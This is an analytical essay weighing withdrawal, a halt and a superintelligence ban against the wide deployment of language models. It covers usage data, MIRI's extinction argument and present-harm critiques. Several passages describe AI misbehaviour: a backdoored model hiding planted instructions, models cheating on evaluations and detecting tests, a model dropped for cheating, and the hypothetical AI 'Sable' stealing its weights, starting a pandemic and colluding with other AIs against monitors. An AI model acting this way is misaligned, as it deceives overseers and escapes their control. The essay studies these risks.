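# Whether the case against building large language models survives their wide deployment

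## What "not building" can mean when the models are already in use

Large language models write text and code, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. They became a mass product after November 30, 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a chat service built on them. Some people think nobody should build the advanced versions. Others reply that the technology is already spreading, regardless of the critics' consent, and that safety work should shape it instead of trying to stop it. The strength of that reply depends on what "not building" means. A model goes through several stages between the collection of raw text and public use, and someone could want to stop the process at any of them or reverse it.

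### How developers make and run a model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength, called weights. A large model has billions of them. In training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that might come next. An algorithm compares these probabilities with the piece that actually followed and adjusts the weights slightly to make that piece more probable. Training looks for the weights that maximize the sum of log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the piece of text at position t. Nobody writes grammar or chemistry into the program, so whatever the model has of either is stored in the weights because it improved the predictions.

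The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a team that included more than 100 independent experts, describes the work in stages. Developers first collect and clean the data. Pretraining, the long run of guessing and correcting, then takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which continues text fluently but is not yet much of an assistant. Post-training turns it into one. People write good answers for the model to imitate, rate the answers it gives, or set it problems in mathematics and programming that a computer can mark. This stage needs only moderate computation but a lot of labour. Finally, the developers add the parts that make a product, such as a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful requests. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with such parts.

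Running the finished model for a user is called inference. Each answer takes computation, and recent models use more of it because developers now train them to work through intermediate steps before replying.

The costs of these stages differ enormously. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Only a few organisations can produce a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest general capability at a given date. But the finished model is a file of numbers, and anyone who has the file can copy it for almost nothing.

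Developers can also cheaply copy part of what a model can do without having its file, by training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". This is called distillation. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly spent only about $10,000 on fine-tuning its V3 model this way (excluding pretraining), and some researchers have used as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. Because distillation needs a teacher, it cannot by itself push beyond the best existing model, but it does help weaker models catch up. They could continue to do so even if governments banned new frontier training runs.

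### Open and closed weights

A developer with a finished model must decide what to do with the file. With closed weights, the company keeps it on machines that it controls and lets customers send requests. With open weights, it publishes the file, and anyone with suitable hardware can run or modify the model. (Openness has real advantages, among them independent research on safety.)

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, illustrate the difference with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o. Outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. That August it published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b, which by Casper and colleagues' count had over 3 million downloads a month from the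 Hugging Face repository. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a better one and asked people to use it, but it could not have recalled the copies already downloaded. It also cannot see what people do with those copies. Users have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

How much this matters depends on what the released model can do. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before release on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological risk, and that it scored within 1.2 percentage points of the company's best closed model. Open models generally trail the best closed models by months.

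Access to open models is still unequal, though, and may not last. The largest ones take resources and expertise to run and adapt, so the risk of misuse lies mainly with well-resourced actors, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out. Most people would lose access to a model if hosting companies stopped offering it. A withdrawal order would therefore cut off hospitals and schoolteachers long before it affected a criminal group with its own hardware and a saved copy.

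### Four claims

With this in view, "language models should not be built" can mean at least four things:

- The retrospective claim: nobody should have built the models that now exist.
- Withdrawal: their owners should take them out of service.
- A halt: nobody should develop models more capable than the existing ones, which may stay in use.
- A ban on superintelligence: nobody should build AI that substantially exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

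Pacing is a milder proposal than a halt. Its supporters would let development continue but slow the growth of capability so that safety work can keep up.

People often slide between these claims, but they are logically quite loosely connected. One can regret that anyone built the present models and still think it would be cruel or pointless to switch them off. Supporters of a halt need not want any existing service to close. A halt does rule out superintelligence for as long as it lasts, since a superintelligent system would be more capable than anything available now, but the reverse does not hold: a person could welcome the next several generations of models and object only to the last step. (Whether that position is stable is another matter. If nobody can tell beforehand which training run will cross the line, a ban on superintelligence needs a margin of safety, and with a wide enough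 margin it becomes a halt.)

Deployment affects each claim differently. The spread of gpt-oss-120b does not by itself refute the retrospective claim that publishing it in August 2025 was a mistake, although the downloads may have brought benefits that change that verdict. The model can no longer be fully withdrawn. A more capable successor whose training has not begun has no copies or users, and a superintelligence is even further from existing. Training the successor would require a large cluster of chips, which someone would own and house in some country, and that country's government could forbid the run. Whether the ban would hold is a serious question that depends partly on the supply of chips, but the millions of copies of gpt-oss-120b do not settle it.

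A model that a company has trained but not released falls between one whose weights are public and one whose training has not begun. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it strayed too often from its instructions and tended to cheat, according to TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, a Polish news report that draws on the *Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI had already paid for the training, but no customer had to give up a service and there were no public copies to recall. Most of the difficulty of withdrawing a model comes from its use rather than its existence.

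### How many people use the models

Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI, at a press briefing on December 2, 2026, put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 1.2 billion, of whom over 100 million pay. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) collects the company's earlier figures, which were 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 300 million in December 2024 and 800 million in October 2025. All of these are OpenAI's own counts. Google claims a billion monthly users for its Gemini app, and Meta claimed more than a billion for Meta AI in autumn 2025. TVN24 cautions that monthly figures can't be ranked against a weekly one. Adding the companies' figures together would also count many people more than once, because they use more than one assistant.

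The numbers are much lower among businesses. At the end of July 2026, 22 percent of US businesses used AI, up 4 percentage points since the start of the year, according to Census Bureau data cited by Tran (2026) in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. That figure overstates the use of language models, since the bureau also counts older forms of AI such as voice recognition. But it also counts every firm equally, regardless of size. In the winter of 2025–26, 18 percent of firms used AI, but weighting firms by employment raises the share to 32 percent, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper. Comparisons with earlier years need care because in November 2025 the bureau widened its question from AI used in "producing goods or services" to AI in any business function, as the Federal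 Reserve (2026) explains.

Surveys of individuals give a higher figure again. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that in November 2025 about 41 percent of respondents said they used generative AI for work. The figures differ because large firms employ many people and adopt more often, and because some employees use a chatbot at work when their firm has adopted nothing.

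The growth in the use of agents, which are systems that plan and carry out several steps of a task on their own, is mostly in big companies. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 participants that the consultancy McKinsey ran in May and June 2026. Forty percent of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27 percent a year before. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 percent. "Scaling" is the respondents' own description, and it can mean use in a single department.

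### Use and dependence

Withdrawing the models would be disruptive to the extent that people depend on them. That dependence consists of how much users would lose and how long they would need to find another way of doing the same work. A count of users measures only how many people would notice if the models disappeared.

Most of the evidence suggests that businesses' dependence on AI is still shallow in 2026. Tran reports that about half of the AI-using firms in a February 2026 Census survey appeared not to use it for any specified task. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57 percent of adopting firms used AI in three or fewer business functions. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 alumni of its small-business programme in August 2026. It found that 86 percent used AI, but only 18 percent of those users had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption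 among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). These owners sought out business training, so they are probably ahead of the average. In the McKinsey survey, only 37 percent of respondents credited AI with any effect on their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier.

Business owners see it differently. Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026) reports a US Chamber of Commerce survey in which 78 percent of small businesses that use AI said that limits on access would slow their growth, and 75 percent said that limits would hurt their bottom line. The Chamber is a business lobby, and the owners were guessing about limits they had not experienced. Slower growth is also much less serious than being unable to operate. Still, this survey question is the closest to the issue, and the majorities are large enough to take seriously.

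Reliance on the models seems to be growing, though its present level is less clear. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports, from company data, that people use the service more often and for a broader range of tasks over time. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced "dots", always-on agents that, with permission, watch a user's email and calendar, sign in to websites and pay for purchases, though the user confirms each payment. Someone who has an agent run their correspondence would have more to rebuild without it than someone who asks a chatbot about a recipe and can go back to a cookbook. Something similar may be happening in companies. Nearly a third of the respondents to Tinkoff and colleagues' survey said that their organisations had decided against buying some piece of software because they could build it with coding agents. Such a firm has given up the purchased alternative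 and may need the agents again whenever its own software needs repair.

A large user base can depend little on any one company and still depend a good deal on the technology. ChatGPT users can move to Gemini if OpenAI alone shuts down, but they have no other model to move to if every language model goes out of service.

All of this dependence is on models that already exist. Under a halt, a firm that has reorganised itself around the models of 2026 would keep them but lose the improvement it had been expecting. That could be a large loss, but it differs from losing a working service, so an argument that withdrawing models would be harmful does not establish that a halt would be.

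Deployment may also affect a halt to building in other ways. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, took in $17 billion in its latest quarter and OpenAI brings in $10 billion a quarter, according to Mediasat. Revenue on this scale can help pay for the next training run, and it gives companies a strong reason to resist a ban. If one company stops building, rivals who see the market may build instead. Users may vote against a government that seems to threaten tools they like. Experience with deployed models might also show that the danger is smaller or larger than the critics supposed.

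The question is therefore which of the four claims wide deployment weakens, and how. It could weaken the case for withdrawal because nobody can recall the copies already distributed, and because people who have come to rely on the service would lose out. Neither reason applies directly to a halt or to a ban on superintelligence. Someone who answers those proposals with "it is already everywhere" must also defend a further premise about competitors, money, voters or what people have learned from using the models.

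## The case for a halt on grounds of catastrophic risk

Some people who want a halt expect a future AI system to kill everyone on Earth. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue this in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the problem for two decades, and Soares is its president. In a review of the book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) notes that Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about superintelligence built with anything like current methods, not about any existing system.

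They think someone will eventually build AI more capable than any human, because company executives are trying to and stand to profit, and because AI systems could take over much of the research. They also know of no law of physics that limits a machine to human ability. In *The Problem*, an online statement of much the same argument, MIRI's researchers say they would not rule out such AI within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still twenty years away.

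The argument runs as follows:

1. Developers grow large models by training them and do not design what goes on inside.
2. Training does not reliably give a model the aims that its developers intend.
3. A system far more capable than humans, with aims nobody intended, would probably disempower or kill them.
4. After a failure at that level, humanity would get no second attempt.
5. So nobody should build such a system with present methods.

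### Grown models and their aims

Few specialists dispute that developers grow models through training. An engineer can read ordinary software line by line, but can't look at 500 billion weights and see what behaviour they will produce. According to MIRI, OpenAI researcher Leo Gao said in 2024 that it was accurate to say "we don't understand how neural networks work". One could object that people control many things they don't understand. Farmers bred docile cattle for thousands of years without knowing about genes. Interpretability researchers are also learning how a network's internal configuration relates to its outputs, and may one day spot a dangerous aim before it causes harm.

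MIRI answers that there will be no separate dangerous mechanism to find, because the planning and persistence that would make a system dangerous also make it useful. Training a model not to have suspicious-looking thoughts may only make those thoughts harder to recognise. This is a good reason not to rely on interpretability yet, though it doesn't prove that interpretability must fail.

The claim about aims relies heavily on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who survived and reproduced, and it gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food, which helped them reproduce until such food became abundant. Similarly, a model trained to give helpful answers could acquire a different aim that produces helpful answers during training but not later. An "aim" in this sense need not involve feelings. The chess program Stockfish aims to win in that it defends its queen and works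 around its opponent's moves. Companies want agents that persist in the same way on long tasks, so they train for it.

The argument has some experimental support. In "Sleeper Agents" (January 2024), Anthropic researchers gave a model secret instructions during training, and MIRI recounts that the model could keep them secret under evaluation. Because the researchers planted the instructions, the experiment shows that a hidden aim can survive testing, but not that one will arise by accident. More recently, in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Lawrence Chan, formerly of the testing organisation METR, says that ordinary models increasingly cheat on evaluations and learn when someone is evaluating them. If so, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

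Kraus objects that AI development, unlike evolution, benefits from engineers who can stop the process, try out clever test cases and change course, and from companies that have to sell a useful product and obey the law. Engineers might also get help from AI systems that are capable enough to do alignment research (work on giving AI the aims its developers intend) but not capable enough to be dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system able to solve alignment by itself would already be too dangerous to trust, and that humans can't tell good solutions from bad ones.

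Their claim about human judgement is too sweeping, since researchers could give an AI smaller pieces of work and check each one, though enough small pieces may not add up to a solution. This evidence makes it reasonable to believe that training does not reliably set a model's aims. But predicting disaster with near certainty requires believing that training will almost always fail on the systems that matter, and neither the comparison with evolution nor the experiments establish that.

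### From unintended aims to catastrophe

MIRI argues that a system with odd aims could harm people without hating them, because nearly every aim is easier to achieve for a system that stays switched on, keeps the same aim and controls more resources. Humans could switch it off, retrain it or build a rival, and they depend on land and energy that it could use.

To judge whether an AI could win against humanity, MIRI asks readers to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than humans. They would do about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI concedes that their experiments wouldn't speed up as much, but expects them to compensate by planning more carefully, running fewer tests, and working with tiny machines or engineered microbes, which allow quick experiments.

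Kraus replies that intelligence is not the same as power. In the book's story, an AI called Sable steals its own weights, gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. It repeatedly benefits from people's carelessness. Companies could guard the weights better, and laboratories could do the same with their equipment. Cheap language models could read everything a more capable system writes and flag signs of plotting. Billions of other AI agents might also have reason to stop any single system from taking over. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody knows how to keep those agents on the human side either, and that they might collude. MIRI adds that a superintelligence could prepare many attempts at once and would need only one to succeed.

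Some optimists hope that a superintelligence would keep humans around because trade can benefit even the stronger partner. MIRI counters that people largely stopped keeping horses for work once they had cars. Miller expresses a similar hope in *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*. He thinks even a system with unintended aims might preserve humanity for some practical benefit and leave it a small share of the universe's resources, but he puts the chance of survival at only 10 to 40 percent.

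The risk depends largely on how much more capable a system is than its operators. Better security and monitoring could plausibly contain a slightly cleverer system, at least for a while. They are much less likely to contain one that does centuries of thinking in a week. If the slightly cleverer system comes first and causes visible trouble, people may have time to react.

### No second attempt

Engineers often make things safe by letting them fail and fixing what broke. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this can't work for AI, because developers have to align a system before it is powerful enough to kill them, and the alignment must then hold once it is. They compare this to testing whether a colleague, Bob, would make a good dictator by first making him mock dictator of a town. Bob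 knows that the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out, so his good behaviour is little evidence of what he would do with an army.

Developers could instead fool a weak system into believing it had a chance to seize power, and watch what it did. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system weak enough to be fooled isn't the one that matters. They object similarly to having several superintelligences police one another, because the arrangement would have to work the first time. They also point out that Newtonian mechanics, despite its enormous record of accurate predictions, would have failed for sending a payload to the stars at close to the speed of light. The only warnings were a few small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

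Kraus doubts that there will be such a sharp divide between systems weak enough to study and systems strong enough to kill everyone. If ability grows in small steps, each generation could help make the next one safe. Even then, some system will be the first whose failure would kill everyone, and nobody could learn from that failure. But the smaller the step, the more useful the tests on earlier systems are. A large jump would be more likely if AI systems began building their successors, so recursive self-improvement matters a great deal to this part of the argument.

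Kraus also thinks the book underrates what people may do in the meantime. Job losses or a biological weapons attack could frighten governments into regulating AI long before anyone builds a Sable. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks". Kraus considers that claim so broad that it would need its own book.

### The weaker argument

A reader can be unsure about all of this and still support a halt. Suppose she gives even odds to each of three claims: developers fail to align the first superintelligence, it could then overpower humanity, and no earlier alarm or safeguard prevents this. Multiplying these odds gives a one in eight chance that all three are true. The numbers are invented, but someone who finds the book's case unproven at every step can easily estimate a risk she would never accept when flying.

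The weaker argument therefore depends only on a substantial probability of an irreversible disaster and some prospect that waiting would lower that probability. Kraus calls Yudkowsky's confidence premature but allows that even a "small" chance of extinction is arguably too high.

### What people have estimated

Several researchers have estimated the risk numerically. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) reports a recent estimate from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. The older estimates are mixed.

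| Who and when | What the figure covers | Figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's research leadership, not dated | Human extinction, if governments do not respond aggressively soon | Over 90% | MIRI |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, by 2025 | The journalist Kevin Roose dies at the hands of AI | 99.5% | Kraus |
| Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, August 2023 | Extinction-level catastrophe from superintelligence | 10–90% | MIRI |
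| Geoffrey Hinton, April 2024 | "The existential threat", no period given | Over 50% | MIRI |
| Geoffrey Hinton, not dated | AI wipes out humanity within 20 years | 10% | MIRI |
| James Miller, not dated | Humanity survives | 10–40% | Miller |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans within ten years | Over 10% | Stanciuc |

Averaging these figures would be a mistake, because they measure different things. MIRI's is conditional on governments failing to act. Hubinger's covers only ten years and includes the possibility that nobody builds a superintelligence in that time. If he gave that possibility an even chance, his figure would imply a risk above 20 percent if somebody does build one, assuming that the danger comes only from superintelligence. Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern neural networks, said he would give a figure of 10 percent if he were advising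 governments, but that his actual estimate was much higher. All of these figures are personal judgements, and there is no record of past superintelligences to check them against.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused in September 2026 to put a number on the chance of disaster. In International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*, he says it is very low if people take the right path and could be higher than Hubinger's estimate if they take the wrong one. A forecast already includes the forecaster's guess about what precautions people will take, so a low figure in the table can't show that the precautions are unnecessary.

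### Whether 10 percent is enough

If a superintelligence has a 90 percent chance of killing everyone, building it is a terrible bet even for the builder, and seeing this doesn't require a careful estimate of the benefits. MIRI compares building one to setting off a suicide bomb that also kills the rest of the world.

If the chance that superintelligence causes extinction is 10 percent, some builders might accept the odds, so the argument for a halt needs more. In a world of 8.3 billion people, that chance amounts to 830 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. But a halt helps only if the danger falls while people wait. If ten more years of research cut the risk from 10 to 5 percent, the wait would save 415 million lives in expectation. If the research achieved nothing, people would face the same gamble ten years later. If the risk were 90 percent, they could give up on superintelligence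 for good, but at 10 percent some would rather take the risk eventually, as a patient may accept dangerous surgery for a cure.

A patient who accepts a risky treatment consents for himself, but a company that begins a training run with a 10 percent chance of killing everyone takes that risk on behalf of billions of people who never agreed to it. This objection applies even if the gamble has a positive expected value.

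A 10 percent risk is therefore still enough to support the claim that nobody should build it now, provided that waiting lowers the risk and that the harm from waiting does not outweigh the benefit of that reduction. The claim that nobody should ever build it would require at least a stronger view about consent or about the value of future generations.

### The 2023 letter and the 2025 statement

People could sign public appeals for a pause without accepting MIRI's odds. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking technology companies to pause the development of more powerful models for six months. None of the major companies paused. According to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, the letter's most prominent signatory, Elon Musk, was quietly founding his own AI company at the time.

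The institute tried again in October 2025 with a 30-word statement. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The signatories included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, computer science's top prize. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak also signed, as did Prince Harry and Meghan, former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff Mike Mullen, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck.

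In 2023 the institute asked for a six-month halt to all more powerful models, whatever researchers found in that time. In 2025 it asked instead for a ban on superintelligence alone, with no fixed end.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who signed the statement, wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers say might cause extinction. The distinction has some merit, since few people would say that a regulator has banned a drug by withholding approval until the maker shows that it is safe. Still, a developer who can't meet the condition would not be allowed to build, so for the time being the proposal would have the same effect as a ban. The statement's 30 words also don't specify how many scientists make a broad consensus, or who would count them.

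Some company heads have accepted the idea of a pause if everyone joins. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said so at the World Economic Forum in early 2026, as Hunt notes in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*.

### Coxon's resignation and the objection to pacing

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. In a thread on X, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He acknowledged that Anthropic understood the stakes, but wrote that its staff believed they had to get there first because no one else would act responsibly. Stanciuc reports that Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Amodei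 said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

Coxon gave up his equity by leaving, as Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*, so he had nothing to gain from talking up Anthropic's products. But he had been at the company for only four months and had not seen it compromise safety to beat a competitor, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He was worried about what the pressure to race would lead to. His account is good evidence of what people inside these companies believe and much weaker evidence that they are right. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, admired his courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible, as Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports. (Huang's company earns its money from the chips that a halt would leave idle.)

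Khaleej Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026) quotes the end of the thread, where Coxon asks other researchers whether they should just keep working because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to call for different conditions. His suggestions are fairly moderate. He hopes that recent security incidents will make US companies more willing to sign pacing agreements, and thinks that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving model capabilities.

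Within days Amodei and the heads of OpenAI and xAI called for pacing. But Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, wrote in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that merely slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat", and that only a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence would prevent it.

"Nothing" is too strong. If researchers are three years from a safe method, a slowdown that delays superintelligence by five years could give them time to finish it. Amodei's case for pacing also depends on people using the extra time well. But a slower pace doesn't require companies to stop if no safe method is ready. Coxon told the television network NBC that companies will cut corners if safe development takes ten years and competition leaves them two, according to Infobae's *Podría pasar el año que viene* (2026). Pacing that stretches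 the two years to four would still leave them six years short, and they would go ahead anyway. Under the October 2025 statement, they would have to wait until scientists agreed that they could proceed safely. So Miotti is right that pacing without such a condition leaves the danger in place, though pacing may well reduce it.

### Models in use, and where the line would fall

Coxon does not think present models could cause extinction. He told CNN that the worst they could do was hack into something and perhaps badly damage infrastructure, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. Hubinger likewise called the risk from present models low, but he fears a superintelligence that emerges from recursive self-improvement, which he said was happening faster than Anthropic had expected.

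This is why proponents of a halt think their argument survives deployment. People who use ChatGPT are learning about a system that could not wipe out humanity if it tried. Kraus observes that the predecessors of a superintelligence would so far be rather harmless, mostly chat assistants. That may be some reason for hope about the aims of later models, but it can't show how a system would behave if it had a real chance of taking over. MIRI also argues that deployment makes advanced AI services more costly to shut down as the economy comes to rely on them, so it wants governments to act before critical infrastructure depends on them.

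The argument gives no direct reason to withdraw the models already in use. In *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, another page of their book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that existing AIs such as ChatGPT could keep running on monitored chips. It is less clear which new language models anyone could train. Miotti would prohibit only superintelligence, meaning swarms of fully autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human could control. He would allow other AI for defence, science and commerce.

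Even a ban this narrow needs a margin of safety, and Aaron Scher wants a wide one. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, which presents a treaty proposal, he argues for stopping now or soon rather than going right up to the dangerous line, because nobody knows where it is. *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI*, by the campaign group PauseAI, quotes a Turing Award winner who takes an intermediate position. He suggests starting with a ban on systems more capable than GPT-4 that are allowed to act autonomously. Under that ban, a capable chatbot might be acceptable even if an agent built on the same model was not.

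MIRI's draft international agreement is much stricter. According to its *Summary*, it would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and any post-training above 10²³. The training limit is less than a tenth of the computation used to train GPT-4, the first model to exceed 10²⁵ operations. About 30 models had exceeded 10²⁵ by 2025. A company could keep serving a model trained above the limit but could not train another above it, even one that was no more capable. MIRI sets the limit low partly because algorithmic progress reduces the computation needed to train a dangerous system. The agreement would still allow narrow AI for purposes such as medical diagnosis.

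In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the draft's numbers as guesses that need further study, and accept that governments might begin with smaller steps. According to the *Summary* of MIRI's governance research, its preferred first step is an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to stop frontier development if governments decide to.

Yudkowsky and Soares would let people keep using existing models, but within limits. They want the monitored chips to run only low-capability AIs and not to be used for novel research and development. Under such a rule, a coding agent could probably keep maintaining a shop's accounting software, but its owner could not use it to design its successor.

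## The case against language models on grounds of present harm

Many critics of language models object to harms that people suffer now and don't expect a superintelligence. Companies train models on other people's work without asking, pay very little to some of the workers who clean the data, use a great deal of electricity and sell a product that can hurt its users. Wide deployment doesn't refute these objections, because they concern models already in use, and wider use of a harmful product means more harm.

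### The 2021 paper

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) set out an early version of this case in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru had co-led an AI ethics team at Google. By their count, the largest language model had 8.3 billion weights in 2019 and 1.57 trillion by early 2021. They asked whether anyone needed models of that size.

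Bender and colleagues argued that a huge collection of web text isn't a fair sample of humanity. OpenAI gathered the training text for GPT-2 by following links from Reddit, where 67 percent of American users were men and 64 percent were aged 18 to 29. Cleaning the data could make the bias worse. Another dataset excluded every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words, and so probably lost many pages on which LGBTQ people use such words about themselves. Bender and colleagues wanted developers to collect only as much text as they could document.

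"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" cited an estimate that training one model, together with an automated search for its best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. The paper also argued that it was unjust for people in the Maldives to bear the environmental harm of English-language models when nobody was building comparable ones in Dhivehi, the local language.

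"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is best known for arguing that a language model's training text gives it no access to what the words mean. The paper concludes that a model strings words together by probability, "without any reference to meaning", and calls it a stochastic parrot ("stochastic" means governed by chance). Readers supply the meaning themselves and may then trust the text too much. For example, Israeli police once arrested a Palestinian man after a machine translated his "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them".

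Google forced Gebru and her co-author Margaret Mitchell out of their jobs over the paper, according to the AI Now Institute, a policy research group. In 2023 the institute read the paper as raising the question of whether society should build such models at all. Bender and colleagues recommended something milder, asking researchers to weigh the costs before starting and to look for methods that don't depend on ever larger models. Their position is closer to a halt than to withdrawal, though they did not propose a ban.

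Later models have made part of this argument outdated. Bender and colleagues suspected that large models were passing tests of understanding without the ability those tests were meant to measure. In *Are large language models worth it?*, Carlini (2025) describes a set of difficult science questions on which the best score rose from 55 to 92 percent in about a year, while people without the relevant expertise got about 28 percent. He warns that a good exam for humans may be a poor one for models. But he also cites CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known flaws in about a thousand programs. The best result rose from about 13 to 66 percent, though the higher figure allowed thirty attempts. An attack on a program either works or fails, so a reader's generous interpretation can't explain that result. The models may still not understand anything, but it is no longer plausible that they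 only look competent.

The harms that matter most change as models improve. Better models will probably mistranslate less often, so a case that rests on their mistakes gets weaker with each release. Carlini limits his essay to harms that arise because the models work, such as automated hacking, mass surveillance and lost jobs, which get worse as the models become more capable.

### Refusal and recall

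In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna separate present harms from the catastrophic risks that motivate many supporters of a halt. In a passage that Carlini quotes, they write that people who work on present harms start from civil and human rights, while AI safety starts from "fake scenarios". Carlini finds this unhelpful. He compares the two camps to protesters outside a coal plant, some of whom live in its soot while others fear climate change. Both groups can be right, but they may need different remedies. A soot filter doesn't reduce carbon dioxide emissions, and better pay for data workers wouldn't reduce the risk from superintelligence.

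Bender's advice to ordinary users is more modest than the title of her newsletter post *Friends Don't Let Friends Prompt* suggests. She writes that the goal "isn't a full ban" but making refusal a viable option. She opts out of facial recognition at US airports every time, partly to make it easier for other people to opt out. In April 2026 her newsletter, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, was still urging refusal, this time by patients whose doctors want to record them.

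Hilary Sutcliffe wrote *Large language models don't need a pause on research* (2023) in her own name for the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs. She called models such as ChatGPT faulty products and wanted companies to take them off the market until they could prove them safe. She thought this would be easy compared with Toyota's $3.2 billion recall of 8.1 million cars, because three companies would be taking down software that was making them no money.

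That was a fair point in April 2023. By late 2026, companies were earning billions from their models, and a recall could no longer retrieve the open-weight ones. Sutcliffe's principle that a maker should prove its product safe before selling it holds up better than her estimate of the cost, and a government could apply it to the next model without recalling existing ones.

Carlini reaches no verdict. He works at Anthropic and acknowledges that he would profit if language models succeed, but says he would leave if he thought they did more harm than good. He first gave the essay as a talk to language-model researchers, and told them that about 80 percent of their conference's papers were about making models better and at most 20 percent had anything to do with safety.

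### Authors and data workers

Bender argues that image generators depend on stolen art, and that this is wrong even when the user would never have paid an artist. The same complaint applies to text. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 model, on at least 570 gigabytes of data, very roughly a million books' worth, mostly from the web. Bender and colleagues add that attackers can extract personal details from a model's training data, and that larger models are more vulnerable.

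The best reply is that learning from a text is different from copying it. A novelist who has read a thousand novels doesn't owe their authors a share of her royalties. The comparison is weaker for language models, since no novelist reads a million books and then sells her services to a billion people. Even so, it isn't obvious that each author has lost much, and a company that owes authors money can pay them without shutting down its models.

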